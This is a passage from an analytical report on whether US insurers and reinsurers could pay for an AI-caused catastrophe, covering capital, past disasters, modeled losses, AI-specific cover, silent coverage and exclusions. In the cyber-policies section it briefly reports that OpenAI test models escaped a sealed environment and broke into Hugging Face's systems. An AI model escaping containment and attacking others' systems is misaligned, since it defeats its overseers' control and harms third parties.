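| $100 billion | $760 billion | $758 billion | $2 billion | $98 billion |
| $200 billion | $860 billion | $845 billion | $15 billion | $185 billion |
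| $400 billion | $1,060 billion | $983 billion | $77 billion | $323 billion |
| $600 billion | $1,260 billion | $1,090 billion | $170 billion | $430 billion |
| $800 billion | $1,460 billion | $1,150 billion | $310 billion | $490 billion |

After an $800 billion catastrophe, insurers would have paid out about 40% of their capital. The other $720 billion would still belong to companies that did not owe it. Insurers also pay less of each additional dollar of loss than of the one before. When the loss rises from $600 billion to $800 billion, they pay only $60 billion more, because many of the insurers that owe the extra claims have already run out of capital.

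When an insurer fails, its other customers are creditors too, so victims of the catastrophe might share the shortfall with them. Someone claiming for an unrelated car crash, for example, might also receive less than the policy promised.

The estimates change somewhat with the choice of data. Desjardins and Dionne also ran versions with ten years of data from a different part of the accounts and with fifteen years of data. In these versions, insurers would have paid 74.1% and 76.0% of total losses after the $800 billion catastrophe. That puts the amount they could pay from capital between $420 billion and $490 billion. Treating companies with the same owner as one insurer raises the share paid after a $600 billion catastrophe from 86.5% to 88.7%. This approach assumes that a parent company would always rescue a failing subsidiary, although limited liability generally allows it to refuse.

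### Changes since 1997

US insurers can pay for much larger catastrophes than they could in 1997, when a $200 billion loss would have left $75 billion of claims unpaid. In 2023, a $200 billion loss would have left $15 billion unpaid, though $200 billion was worth far less by then.

The improvement since 2020 is less certain. For a $200 billion catastrophe, the share of all claims paid rose from 97.7% to 98.2%, but the unpaid amount stayed at about $15 billion. The share rose only because ordinary claims had grown, making the catastrophe a smaller part of the total. For a $600 billion catastrophe, the unpaid amount did fall, from $243 billion to $170 billion.

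Part of that fall probably reflects inflation. The average detrended correlation between insurers' losses and the industry's rose from 0.24 in 2020 to 0.36 in 2023, and higher correlations raise the estimated payments. Industry losses grew by about $24 billion a year from 2014 to 2021 and then by about $69 billion a year. A straight trend line doesn't capture that acceleration, so most insurers' losses would have ended the period above their trend lines together. Under the formula, this implies that insurers would share a catastrophe more evenly, but a general rise in car repair costs is weak evidence of how they would share the losses from a hurricane or a faulty AI system.

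Capital has also become more concentrated. The largest company in the database held 10% of US insurers' capital in 1997 and 18%, or $226 billion, in 2023. Desjardins and Dionne suggest that concentrating capital in the largest insurers has probably raised capacity. That seems right only if those insurers also took on a matching share of the losses.

### How well the method fits an AI catastrophe

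The correlations for 2023 use data from 2014 to 2023, when storms, car crashes and lawsuits caused most claims and AI caused very few. They show which insurers tend to have bad years together. An AI catastrophe could cause losses at a quite different group of insurers, depending on which insurers' customers used the faulty system and which policies covered the damage.

A hurricane can ruin insurers in one region while insurers elsewhere owe nothing. A fault in software that businesses everywhere use could cause claims at nearly every commercial insurer. For the same total loss, policyholders would then receive more than the response function implies, because less capital would be left unused at insurers with few claims. In the limiting case, where each insurer's losses are exactly proportional to its capital, the insurers in the 2023 sample could pay $1.21 trillion before any of them failed.

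AI losses could also be more concentrated than hurricane losses. Suppose insurers with 30% of the capital had sold all the affected policies and the others had excluded AI. Those insurers could pay at most about $360 billion from capital, and well under that if the losses were uneven among them. Even losses that exactly followed market shares would not be proportional to capital, because some insurers hold much more capital per dollar of business than others.

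Correlation between insurers helps policyholders only once a loss of a given size has happened, whereas correlation between policies makes large losses more likely. *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?* (Cummins 2005) gives a formula for the capital an insurer needs to keep its chance of failure below a target. With a target of 1% and 10,000 independent policies whose losses each have a standard deviation of $1 million, an insurer needs about $23,000 of capital per policy. If the correlation between any two policies is just 0.01, it needs about $234,000 per policy. A shared AI model could easily create that much correlation between customers who have nothing else in common, and insurers that hadn't noticed it would hold roughly a tenth of the capital they needed.

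The calculation excludes foreign reinsurers. Because it uses net losses, it assumes that they pay everything they owe, without testing whether they could. If a catastrophe caused $300 billion of insured losses in the United States and foreign reinsurers owed $100 billion of that, the response function would apply to the remaining $200 billion. If the reinsurers then paid only half of their share, US insurers' net losses would rise to $250 billion. Past net losses also do not show what happens when losses from an event exceed the limit of an insurer's reinsurance, as the factory losses did, because this rarely happens in ordinary years.

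The statistical assumptions mostly make the estimates too optimistic. Dionne and Desjardins acknowledge that extreme catastrophe losses are much more likely than a normal distribution allows, and that they may have overestimated capacity as a result. The formula also keeps sᵢ the same however large the industry's loss becomes, which implies that the coastal insurer's losses are as predictable after a $600 billion catastrophe as after a $6 billion one. But the gap between lucky and unlucky insurers would surely widen in a larger catastrophe, leaving more money unused at the lucky ones.

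The individual correlations are also very rough. Each is based on ten observations, so its margin of error is about 0.3 in either direction, nearly as large as the average correlation. Many of these errors should cancel out across 1,445 companies. But some detrended correlations in 2023 were as low as −0.95, and the formula assigns an insurer with a negative correlation fewer claims as the catastrophe grows. A negative correlation may accurately describe a specialist insurer's past decade but still be a poor basis for forecasting its claims in a disaster that doubles the industry's losses.

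### Limits that apply before the capital is gone

In the response function, every insurer can pay claims until it has nothing left. An insurer would stop functioning normally well before then, for reasons the formula leaves out.

State regulators require each insurer to hold capital in line with its risks, and they can intervene or take control when it has too little. Suppose they require insurer A to hold $15 billion. If A pays $40 billion of claims from its $50 billion of capital, it has $10 billion left. Its policyholders have received everything they were owed, but A may have to stop selling policies until it raises another $5 billion. The requirement therefore reduces the loss that A can take and still carry on as before from $50 billion to $35 billion, but it doesn't reduce the amount A can pay to victims.

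An insurer needs that remaining capital because its other risks continue after the catastrophe. Claims on older policies may cost more than expected, and investments may fall in value. The American Academy of Actuaries (2001) stresses that the total an insurer needs depends on how such risks interact. The response function uses capital at the end of the previous year, so it leaves out any fall in the markets that the catastrophe itself causes.

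A rating downgrade can make an insurer lose much of its business while it is still solvent, because many business customers buy only from highly rated insurers. Terrorism insurance gives one indication of how large a loss rating agencies consider dangerous. The federal government shares terrorism losses above a deductible that each insurer must bear itself. According to the Wharton Risk Management Center's *TRIA after 2014* (2014), rating agencies regarded a deductible equal to 15% of an insurer's surplus as an important threshold, and a number of insurers had already reached or passed it. For the whole US industry, which had $1.27 trillion of surplus at the end of 2025, 15% is about $190 billion. This is only a rough guide, because the threshold concerns a possible loss, not one that has already happened. Still, under the response function, insurers would pay about 98% of all claims after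 a catastrophe of that size, so widespread downgrades could come long before widespread defaults.

Insurers can run short of cash while they still have capital. An insurer usually has to pay its customers before it collects from its reinsurers. It may own shares in subsidiaries that it can't sell quickly, or bonds that have lost value since it bought them. If its accounts list bonds at $10 billion, close to their purchase price, but it can sell them for only $9 billion, a forced sale reduces its reported capital by $1 billion. Property claims are more likely than lawsuits to cause a cash shortage because they fall due sooner.

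When an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund covers some of its unpaid claims and charges the cost to the surviving insurers, so B would have to give up some of its $40 billion to A's customers. These payments move the outcome closer to Borch's benchmark after the event, but the response function leaves them out. The surviving insurers may not be able to afford the charge, however. A study of Canada in Asia Insurance Review estimated that an earthquake with C$35 billion of insured damage would cause 18 insurers to fail, even if regulators were lenient, and that solvent insurers would then owe levies in proportion to their market shares. *Insurance Guaranty Funds* (2025), by Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, provides evidence that well-capitalized insurers sell less insurance in US states where other insurers have failed, partly to keep their levies small.

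Many insurers can fail even when the industry pays nearly all claims. In the 1997 estimates, a $100 billion catastrophe would make 136 companies insolvent, while the industry would pay over 90% of what it owed. Cummins and colleagues concluded that the industry could fund such an event, but that doing so would disrupt insurance markets and raise prices for all types of property and liability cover.

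The survivors would have less capital to support new policies. If A needs a dollar of capital for each dollar of annual premiums, the fall in its capital from $50 billion to $10 billion would let it sell only a fifth as much cover as before. The Congressional Budget Office, which studied this effect when Congress was considering federal help with terrorism insurance, found that large unexpected losses reduce the supply of insurance mainly by cutting insurers' net worth.

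Reinsurers face the same constraint. *A Dynamic Model of Extreme Risk Coverage* (Lemoyne de Forges, Bibas and Hallegatte, 2011) simulates a market in which reinsurers decide each year how much risk to cover while keeping their probability of default below a limit. In the simulation, reinsurers offered less cover at higher prices after a large loss. A run of smaller losses could do more damage than one larger loss, which would matter if AI failures recurred for several years before anyone fixed the cause.

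## Checking the estimate against the largest insured losses on record

No insured disaster has come close to using up the industry's capital. The costliest, Hurricane Katrina, caused insured losses equal to about a sixth of the surplus US property-casualty insurers then held, and the federal flood program paid part of those losses. Past events can therefore test estimates of how much insurers could pay only at the lower end, up to a catastrophe of roughly $200 billion today. They are more useful for showing how insurers behave after a large loss. In some cases, insurers stopped selling a type of cover while they still had most of their capital.

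The table's natural disaster losses come from Aon's *2026 Climate and Catastrophe Insight* (2026), which converts them to 2025 dollars using US consumer prices. Claims Journal (2011) reported the figure for the September 11, 2001 attacks, which is a later total from the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body. The last two columns compare each loss with US policyholders' surplus at the end of the previous year. Claims Journal (2012) gives the surplus for 2010, the NAIC's accounts give those for 2016 and 2024, and the others are approximate.

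| Event | Insured loss at the time | In 2025 dollars | US surplus beforehand | Loss as a share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | $16 billion | $37 billion | about $160 billion | 10% |
| Attacks of September 11, 2001 | $32.5 billion | about $59 billion | about $320 billion | 10% |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | $65 billion | $107 billion | about $390 billion | 17% |
| Tohoku earthquake and two US tornado outbreaks, 2011 | $50 billion | $72 billion | $557 billion | 9% |
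| Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, 2017 | $93 billion | $123 billion | $734 billion | 13% |
| Covid-19 claims, from 2020 | about $40 billion | about $50 billion | about $850 billion | 5% |
| Hurricane Ian, 2022 | $54 billion | $59 billion | about $1 trillion | 5% |
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | $41 billion | $41 billion | $1.14 trillion | 4% |

The shares are only a rough way to compare events from different years, because US insurers did not bear all of these losses. Foreign reinsurers paid part of most of them, Japanese insurers and their reinsurers paid for Tohoku, and Aon's figures include losses covered by public schemes such as the federal flood program. Claims Journal lists Katrina's insured property losses as $41.1 billion, which would be about 10% of surplus. The 2011 row understates that year's total because it omits floods in Thailand and earthquakes in New Zealand.

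Capital has grown faster than record losses. The Los Angeles fires cost slightly more than Andrew after inflation, but they amounted to 4% of surplus, compared with 10% for Andrew. A loss equal to Katrina's share of surplus would now be about $215 billion. Insurers also hold more capital relative to the premiums they write. At the end of 2008 they had written 95 cents of premiums per dollar of surplus, a stronger position than before any major catastrophe of the previous 25 years, according to ProgramBusiness' *Having Weathered Market Storms, Insurers Are Ready for Hurricane Season*. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 77 cents.

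Covid-19 cost insurers much less than they first feared. In May 2020, Lloyd's forecast $107 billion of claims worldwide for that year, plus $96 billion of losses on insurers' investments. Markets soon recovered, and insurers later reported roughly $40 billion of claims, a tiny part of the pandemic's economic cost. Policy wording explains much of the difference. Most business interruption policies pay only after physical damage, and US courts mostly ruled that the virus had not physically damaged the restaurants and shops that had to close. In 2021, Britain's Supreme Court interpreted some differently worded policies in customers' favor. An AI failure that stopped businesses without physically damaging anything would probably lead to the same dispute, and a few court rulings could change the insured loss by tens of billions of dollars.

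### Hurricane Andrew: failed insurers and new reinsurers

Hurricane Andrew led to 790,000 insurance claims, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Lawmakers Must Be Careful in Managing Hurricane Risk* (2007). The number of insurers it ruined is eight in the Chicago Fed's primer, 11 in Kent's *This time the Sunshine State's issues are man-made*, and 12 in Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997). Those insurers left $400 million in claims unpaid according to Fortune, and $500 million on nearly 25,000 claims according to PropertyCasualty360.

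Either figure is about 3% of the $15.5 billion that insurers owed for Andrew, a loss equal to 10% of their surplus. That unpaid share is close to what the response function would predict. In the 2023 estimates, a $100 billion catastrophe equals about 8% of insurers' capital and leaves about 2% of the loss unpaid.

But this match depends on State Farm's rescue of its home insurance subsidiary. The subsidiary, State Farm Fire & Casualty, was the largest US home insurer and lost $4 billion, a quarter of the insured loss. Fortune reports that the loss made it insolvent and that its parent company, the car insurer, had to put in emergency capital. Desjardins and Dionne's main estimate treats each company separately, so it would have counted State Farm Fire as a failure. Without the parent's help, the unpaid share could have been several times larger.

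The surviving insurers then struggled to buy reinsurance. Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *A bitter-sweet memory* reports that property catastrophe reinsurance "essentially evaporated" worldwide. Fortune reports that insurers bid up its price by as much as 100%, while Kent reports that rates tripled. Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, found an even larger increase, with prices in 1993 at five to seven times their historical average. They measured price as the premium divided by the claims a reinsurer should expect to pay. This measure also rises if a reinsurer charges the same premium for a contract that starts paying only at a higher loss.

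These prices attracted new money. Mid Ocean Re opened in Bermuda in November 1992, less than three months after Hurricane Andrew. By the following spring, eight new reinsurers had brought in $4 billion, about a quarter of what Andrew had cost insurers. After 1994, prices fell and insurers bought somewhat more reinsurance, even though the Northridge earthquake in California had just cost them another $15 billion.

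Froot and O'Connell also studied why prices rise after a disaster, using contracts that the broker Guy Carpenter arranged between 1970 and 1994. Prices may rise because insurers learn that the risk is higher than they thought. For example, insurers learned from Hurricane Andrew that houses in Homestead, Florida, stood up badly to high winds, so hurricane cover should have cost more all along. Prices may also rise because reinsurers have lost capital and find it expensive to raise more.

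We can distinguish between these explanations by looking at contracts that don't cover hurricanes. A shortage of capital should affect the price of earthquake cover in California, because the same capital backs earthquake and hurricane cover, but a discovery about Florida houses should not. Froot and O'Connell found that the shortage was the more important cause. After they controlled for each contract's exposure, a $10 billion catastrophe raised average prices by 19% to 40% and reduced the quantity of reinsurance that insurers bought by 5% to 16%.

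An AI catastrophe that used up much of reinsurers' capital could therefore make hurricane and earthquake cover more expensive too. The percentages are out of date because $10 billion was a much larger share of reinsurers' capital in the early 1990s than it is now.

### September 11 and the withdrawal of terrorism cover

The September 11 attacks caused losses under many kinds of policy at once. Canadian Underwriter published an early breakdown by the Insurance Information Institute, which then expected a total of about $40 billion.

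| Type of claim | Estimated loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Business interruption | $11 billion | 27% |
| Liability, apart from aviation | $10 billion | 25% |
| Property other than the twin towers | $6 billion | 15% |
| The twin towers | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| Aviation liability | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| Life insurance | $2.7 billion | 7% |
| Workers' compensation | $2 billion | 5% |

The twin towers made up less than a tenth of the estimate, and businesses' lost income cost more than all the property damage. Hartwig (2021), in *September 11, 2001*, notes that life, disability and workers' compensation insurers had never suffered catastrophic losses before. An insurer could have limited the value of the buildings it covered in lower Manhattan and still owed large sums for the people who worked in them, the businesses that had to close and the airlines. A single AI failure could cause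 losses to accumulate in the same way, by injuring people, stopping production and leading to lawsuits against several companies.

Insurers took years to find out what they owed. A year after the attacks, Paul Kleindorfer of the Wharton School told Knowledge at Wharton that business interruption claims alone could be from "a few billion to several tens of billions" of dollars. The institute's later total of $32.5 billion was about a fifth below its early estimate. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* still gives about $40 billion. Inflation may explain the higher figure, since Insurance Journal's *9/11 and Insurance* (2009) gives $39.5 billion in 2008 dollars. These figures would have been higher without a government compensation program, which relieved airlines and their insurers of billions of dollars in liability.

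Insurers could afford the loss. It was about 10% of US insurers' surplus, and reinsurers, many of them foreign, paid about two thirds of it. Yet insurers and reinsurers widely stopped covering terrorism, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes as a risk that insurers had mispriced. Many bank loans required borrowers to have insurance that was no longer on sale. According to the paper, this grounded commercial aircraft and halted major construction projects. Property insurance premiums rose by only 5%, so the main change was in what the policies covered.

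A lack of capital can't explain why insurers reacted this way to terrorism. *How 9/11 changed the insurance sector*, from City St George's, explains it better with the usual tests of whether a risk is insurable: losses should be reasonably random and independent, the largest possible loss should be calculable, and insurers should have enough data to set a price. Terrorists choose their targets and try to concentrate the harm, and insurers had little relevant history to work from. Reinsurers could charge more after Andrew for a risk they roughly understood, but after September 11 they had no good way to tell whether double or ten times the old price would be enough.

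Exclusions written after an event don't reduce what insurers owe for that event. If an AI catastrophe happened tomorrow, insurers would have to pay claims under the terms of existing policies, and customers would lose cover only as those policies came up for renewal. The victims of a second AI catastrophe a year later could be largely uninsured, even if insurers had plenty of capital.

Trout and colleagues also argue that insurers could make an AI catastrophe much more expensive for the economy by suddenly withdrawing cover. In their worst case, this helps turn about $100 billion of direct damage into several trillion dollars of lost GDP, at least 20 times as much. Their figures for September 11 give little support to such a large multiple. They put the total cost at $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for lives lost and $42 billion for property, so the total was less than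 three times the direct loss. They also attribute most of the indirect cost to fear among consumers, which leaves the effect of the insurance withdrawal unknown. Federal intervention probably kept the multiple down in 2001, so it could be higher for an AI catastrophe without such help.

### Cases in which cover came back quickly

New capital arrived after September 11 as quickly as it had after Andrew. The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, lists seven reinsurers in the "Class of 2001", including Arch Capital and Axis Capital. But terrorism cover remained scarce until Congress created a federal backstop in late 2002. Investors put money into insurance in general, but this did not make the new companies willing to cover terrorism.

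Private insurance for hurricane wind damage has recovered without a federal backstop. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, another group of new companies attracted $13.3 billion in capital, of which sidecars accounted for nearly $5 billion. US insurers' surplus fell by 3.3% in the first nine months of 2011, but insurers remained solvent.

Hurricane Ian struck in 2022, when investment losses also cut insurers' capital, and reinsurers raised prices and tightened terms in 2023. Prices were already falling again when the Los Angeles fires broke out, and they kept falling because reinsurers had record capital. A $40 billion loss no longer seems large enough to disrupt the market.

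The recovery after 2023 was only partial. Insurers could buy reinsurance, but contracts still start paying at higher losses than they used to, so insurers had to bear more of the smaller losses themselves. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* estimates that a group of 20 leading reinsurers paid 13.5% of the world's insured natural catastrophe losses in 2025, compared with the 20% it expects over the long term.

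These cases suggest that cover returns quickly when insurers believe they can price the risk. Insurance Portal reports that Swiss Re made a similar point in September 2026. Swiss Re sees the main constraint as insurers' ability to commit capital confidently to complex risks, rather than the amount of capital available.

If investigators traced the losses from an AI catastrophe to one faulty update and the developer fixed it, insurers might treat the catastrophe like a hurricane and simply charge more. If attackers caused the losses using AI systems that were still improving rapidly, insurers would know little about the next attack and would probably react more as they did in 2001.

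### Modeled losses larger than any on record

Because the record is short, insurers also use computer models to estimate rarer losses. They describe these losses by their return period, which is one divided by the chance of losses at least that high in a given year. A 100-year loss therefore has a 1% chance each year, and a 250-year loss has a 0.4% chance. If the risk stays the same, the chance of at least one 100-year loss within 30 years is 26%.

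Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) ranks 100,000 simulated years of storms, earthquakes, floods and fires by their total insured property losses to calculate return periods. The 100-year loss, for example, is the level that losses reach or exceed in about 1,000 of those years.

| Measure | Worldwide insured loss in one year | Above the average year |
|---|---|---|
| Average year | $171 billion | – |
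| 20-year loss | $309 billion | $138 billion |
| 100-year loss | $477 billion | $306 billion |
| 250-year loss | $606 billion | $435 billion |

These are annual totals, which may include several disasters. The last column is the better comparison with capital, because premiums should already cover the average year. According to a rough check with the US response function, US insurers could pay about four fifths of the $435 billion if they had to bear all of it. In practice, foreign insurers and reinsurers would bear part of the loss, so policyholders should receive more than that.

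Swiss Re Institute gives very bad years a higher probability than Verisk does. It estimates that insured natural catastrophe losses would be $148 billion in 2026 if they followed their long-term trend, and $320 billion in a peak year, defined as a year when losses exceed the trend by at least one standard deviation. It puts the chance of a loss that large at 10%. Verisk's model puts the chance of a loss of $309 billion or more at only 5%, even though Verisk's average is higher than Swiss Re Institute's trend. Two well-equipped forecasters of natural disasters therefore differ by about a factor of two on the probability of a $300 billion year. Estimates of the probability of a similar loss from AI should be much less certain, because there is no comparable record to base them on.

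The estimates also change quickly. Verisk's 100-year loss was $285 billion in its 2021 report, 40% below the 2026 figure. The estimate rose partly because the amount and value of insured property grew, and partly because Verisk added models for countries and hazards that the earlier figure left out. An insurer that held enough capital for the 100-year loss in 2021 would have had far too little by 2026.

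S&P Global Ratings expects 19 of the 20 reinsurers it tested to keep their current capital and earnings scores after a 250-year loss, and all 20 to do so after a 100-year loss. It also thinks reinsurers could probably withstand industry losses of more than $300 billion and still have enough capital to meet its strictest standard, a 99.99% confidence level.

Much of this resilience comes from profits. S&P forecasts that the group will earn $51 billion before tax in 2026, after allowing about $21.5 billion for catastrophe claims. The reinsurers could therefore pay about $73 billion of catastrophe claims before they began to lose capital. If they paid their usual 20% of the industry's losses, those losses would have to reach about $360 billion before that happened.

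That margin would be smaller if reinsurers had to pay a larger share of the losses. Reinsurers as a whole paid about two thirds of the losses from September 11. If S&P's group had to pay two thirds of an AI catastrophe, insured losses of about $110 billion would use up the same $73 billion. This is an extreme case, because the group does not include every reinsurer and many of today's contracts leave more of a loss with the primary insurer. S&P's result also depends on other companies' ability to pay, because the reinsurers in its group have, on average, passed on about half of their exposure to a 250-year loss by buying reinsurance themselves.

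### The industry's dry run

The insurance industry has rehearsed for one disaster that resembles an AI catastrophe more closely than a hurricane does. Hook's *A series of catastrophic events* describes an exercise in which 28 organizations, including Lloyd's, Aon and several large insurers, worked through about $200 billion of insured losses. The insurer Hiscox led the exercise, and the consulting firm McKinsey ran it.

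In the scenario, a cyberattack cut off electricity to 93 million people in the United States, a category 5 hurricane hit Miami, and the stock market fell by 16%. A major reinsurer then defaulted, which delayed payments to the insurers that relied on it. The market fall and the default are two of the most important factors that the response function leaves out.

The participants concluded that the London market had enough cash to keep operating. They also reported ready access to more capital, but this is the weakest part of the result. They were answering after several years of low losses and described the market as "awash with capital". Investors who had just lost 16% on their shares might be less willing to provide new capital. They might also prefer to invest elsewhere, since Bermuda attracted more new capital than Lloyd's after the disasters of both 2001 and 2005.

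The exercise's $200 billion would have been a record when the participants met, but the industry now has to expect losses of that size from weather alone. Verisk's *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* (2026) estimates that one significant US hurricane in a year otherwise like 2025 could bring that year's insured losses to about $200 billion.

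## Finding how much cover is committed to AI risk in advance

An insurer owes nothing for a loss that its policies do not cover, however much capital it has. Suppose ten insurers have $500 billion of capital between them and have sold AI policies with limits that add up to $2 billion. If an AI failure costs their customers $100 billion, the insurers pay at most $2 billion, because that is their committed cover, the sum of the policy limits they agreed to before the event. The response function does not include committed cover.

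For ordinary risks, insurers commit to much more cover than they hold in capital because they don't expect every policy to pay its full limit in the same year. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) roughly estimated the total limits on US property-casualty policies by dividing $0.9 trillion of premiums by an assumed price of 2% to 3% of the limit. This gives $30 trillion to $45 trillion, or about 27 to 41 times the industry's surplus at the time. The article's main text guesses that the limits are at most about ten times surplus, which doesn't fit this estimate.

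Most of the cover that could pay for an AI catastrophe is in policies that don't mention AI. Limits on policies that explicitly cover AI are tiny by comparison. Nobody seems to have published a total for the cover in policies that don't mention AI, so the best we can do is look at its parts separately.

### Policies written for AI

A few specialist firms sell cover that names AI failures. Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's insurers, offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and pays if a system falls short of a target accuracy agreed with the customer. Trout and colleagues think the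 largest business users will need limits 10 to 100 times higher than those on sale.

If 1,000 companies had each bought $25 million of this cover, insurers would have committed $25 billion. The true figure is probably much lower, since Armilla and AIUC had been selling these policies for less than two years by mid-2026.

Many of these policies might also pay little in a catastrophe. Insurers worry most about a defect in a model that thousands of their customers share, and three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80% of the business market for such models. An add-on to cyber policies from the insurer AXA XL already covers companies that build or deploy their own generative models, but not companies that use a service such as ChatGPT. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model. Under that exclusion, a hospital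 could claim for an AI agent that its own staff had set up badly, but not for a fault in the model the agent runs on. Without detailed logs, it would often be impossible to tell which had caused the loss.

### Cover for the leading developers

OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a *Financial Times* report from October 2025 that CSIS cites. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. If five developers each had $300 million of cover, their combined limits would equal that settlement.

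Anthropic's prospectus also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence that such an incident is likely. The settlement shortfall is better evidence about the cover, because it has already happened.

Insurers provide much higher limits to single customers when they understand the risk. Trout found policies in the low billions of dollars for airlines and nuclear operators, and puts the largest combined programs below $20 billion. CSIS quotes Aon's Kevin Kalinich as saying that insurers can't afford one AI provider's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

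Insurers could have to pay for an AI catastrophe through policies other than the developer's own. Suppose an AI control system causes explosions at 50 chemical plants. The plants' property insurers pay for the damage first, up to their policy limits, which could easily total many billions of dollars. They may then try to recover the money from the developer, whose liability insurers would pay up to $300 million. A low limit on the developer's cover therefore leaves the property insurers with more of the loss, but does not reduce what they owe the plants.

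Developers' contracts make that recovery harder. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that paid $2 million over that period and lost $100 million could recover at most $2 million, and its insurer would normally face the same limit. But the cap should not limit claims by people who live near a plant, because they never signed the contract.

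### Cyber policies

If attackers used AI to break into thousands of companies, many of the losses would be of a kind that cyber policies already cover. Lloyd's 2022 figure for global cyber premiums, just over $9 billion, is a starting point for estimating the total limits on these policies. Trout reports that a cyber policy typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its limit a year, and occasionally ten times as much for very large and complex customers.

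| Yearly price as a share of the limit | Total limits that $9 billion of premiums would buy |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | $18 trillion |
| 0.5% | $1.8 trillion |
| 5% | $180 billion |

This hundredfold range is too wide to be much of an estimate. The lower half seems more plausible, because large customers pay higher prices and probably account for much of the premium. But even $180 billion is 20 times a year's premiums, so cyber insurers depend on most of their customers not claiming at once.

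Insurers have also limited what they would owe after a widespread attack. According to Trout, the vast majority of cyber policies either have small limits or exclude some kinds of cyber catastrophe. Existing policies of all kinds almost certainly exclude war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so losses from an attack that shut down the power grid could be largely uninsured. Policies also have limits per claim. If a technology company has a $5 million limit per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, its insurer owes at most $5 million in total.

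Some insurance policies may also not cover attacks that no human ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS reports that a later review advised companies to check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". A policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

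### Silent coverage

In March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent coverage, meaning cover under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Trout and colleagues. They find most of it in cyber policies, general liability policies, cover for claims against directors and officers, and professional liability policies for technology companies. They give no dollar figure, so we can't calculate total policy limits from that percentage.

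Insurers may not know how much cover they have committed to AI risk. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of its market found that underwriters often can't tell whether a customer uses AI and collect little data about it.

Silent coverage can still pay for AI losses, because courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favor. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, and EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) finds that cyber and general liability policies already cover many AI risks.

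Property policies could matter even more in a physical disaster. They generally pay for a fire whether a person or an AI system started it, unless they exclude cyber causes, as many now do. Trout and colleagues expect silent exposure to spread into property and bodily injury as companies put AI agents in charge of buildings, vehicles and factories.

### The spread of exclusions

Insurers have started to remove silent coverage by writing AI exclusions into their policies. The most widely available exclusions come from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add its forms CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. According to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the exclusions can apply to bodily injury,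 property damage and advertising injury. The forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, which would include most AI agents. Each insurer decides whether to use the forms.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely incorporate it. A defendant could therefore lose its cover because a plaintiff mentions AI in a lawsuit, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

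The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. CSIS, which cites that report, counts more than 60 property-casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. These figures don't measure how much cover has disappeared, because an insurer can get approval for an exclusion and leave it out of its policies, as AIG says it currently intends to do.

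Seven months later, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers hadn't checked their cover.

Exclusions may not work well for cyberattacks that use AI. EconoFact points out that it can be hard to prove whether AI helped to carry out an attack or write the malware. If the insurer has to prove it, it may have to pay the claim. Berkley's wording avoids this problem because an allegation that AI was used is enough for the exclusion to apply.

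Regulators or large markets could quickly shrink silent coverage. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused losses under policies that did not mention cyber risks, Lloyd's required property reinsurance contracts to explicitly cover or exclude cyber risks by 2020. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a similar deadline for AI. This would make insurers' exposure much clearer, but it could remove most of the cover that would pay for an AI catastrophe, because excluding a risk is easier than pricing it.

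### Coding 55 threats against 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed map of what insurers say they cover. It lists 55 threats, such as made-up answers, deepfake fraud and poisoned training data, and compares each with 26 insurance items: 14 products or add-ons that explicitly cover AI, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations.

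| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not applicable, or no public position | 969 | – |

The percentages, including the 52.7%, don't measure how many dollars of cover insurers have committed. Leung and colleagues coded public statements, not claims paid. If a product page named a threat, they counted it as covered without seeing the contract, and they describe their count of covered combinations as an upper bound. They also gave every product equal weight, so a specialist policy with a $25 million limit counts as much as all standard cyber insurance. The six older types of policy don't include general liability, which appears only through its exclusions.

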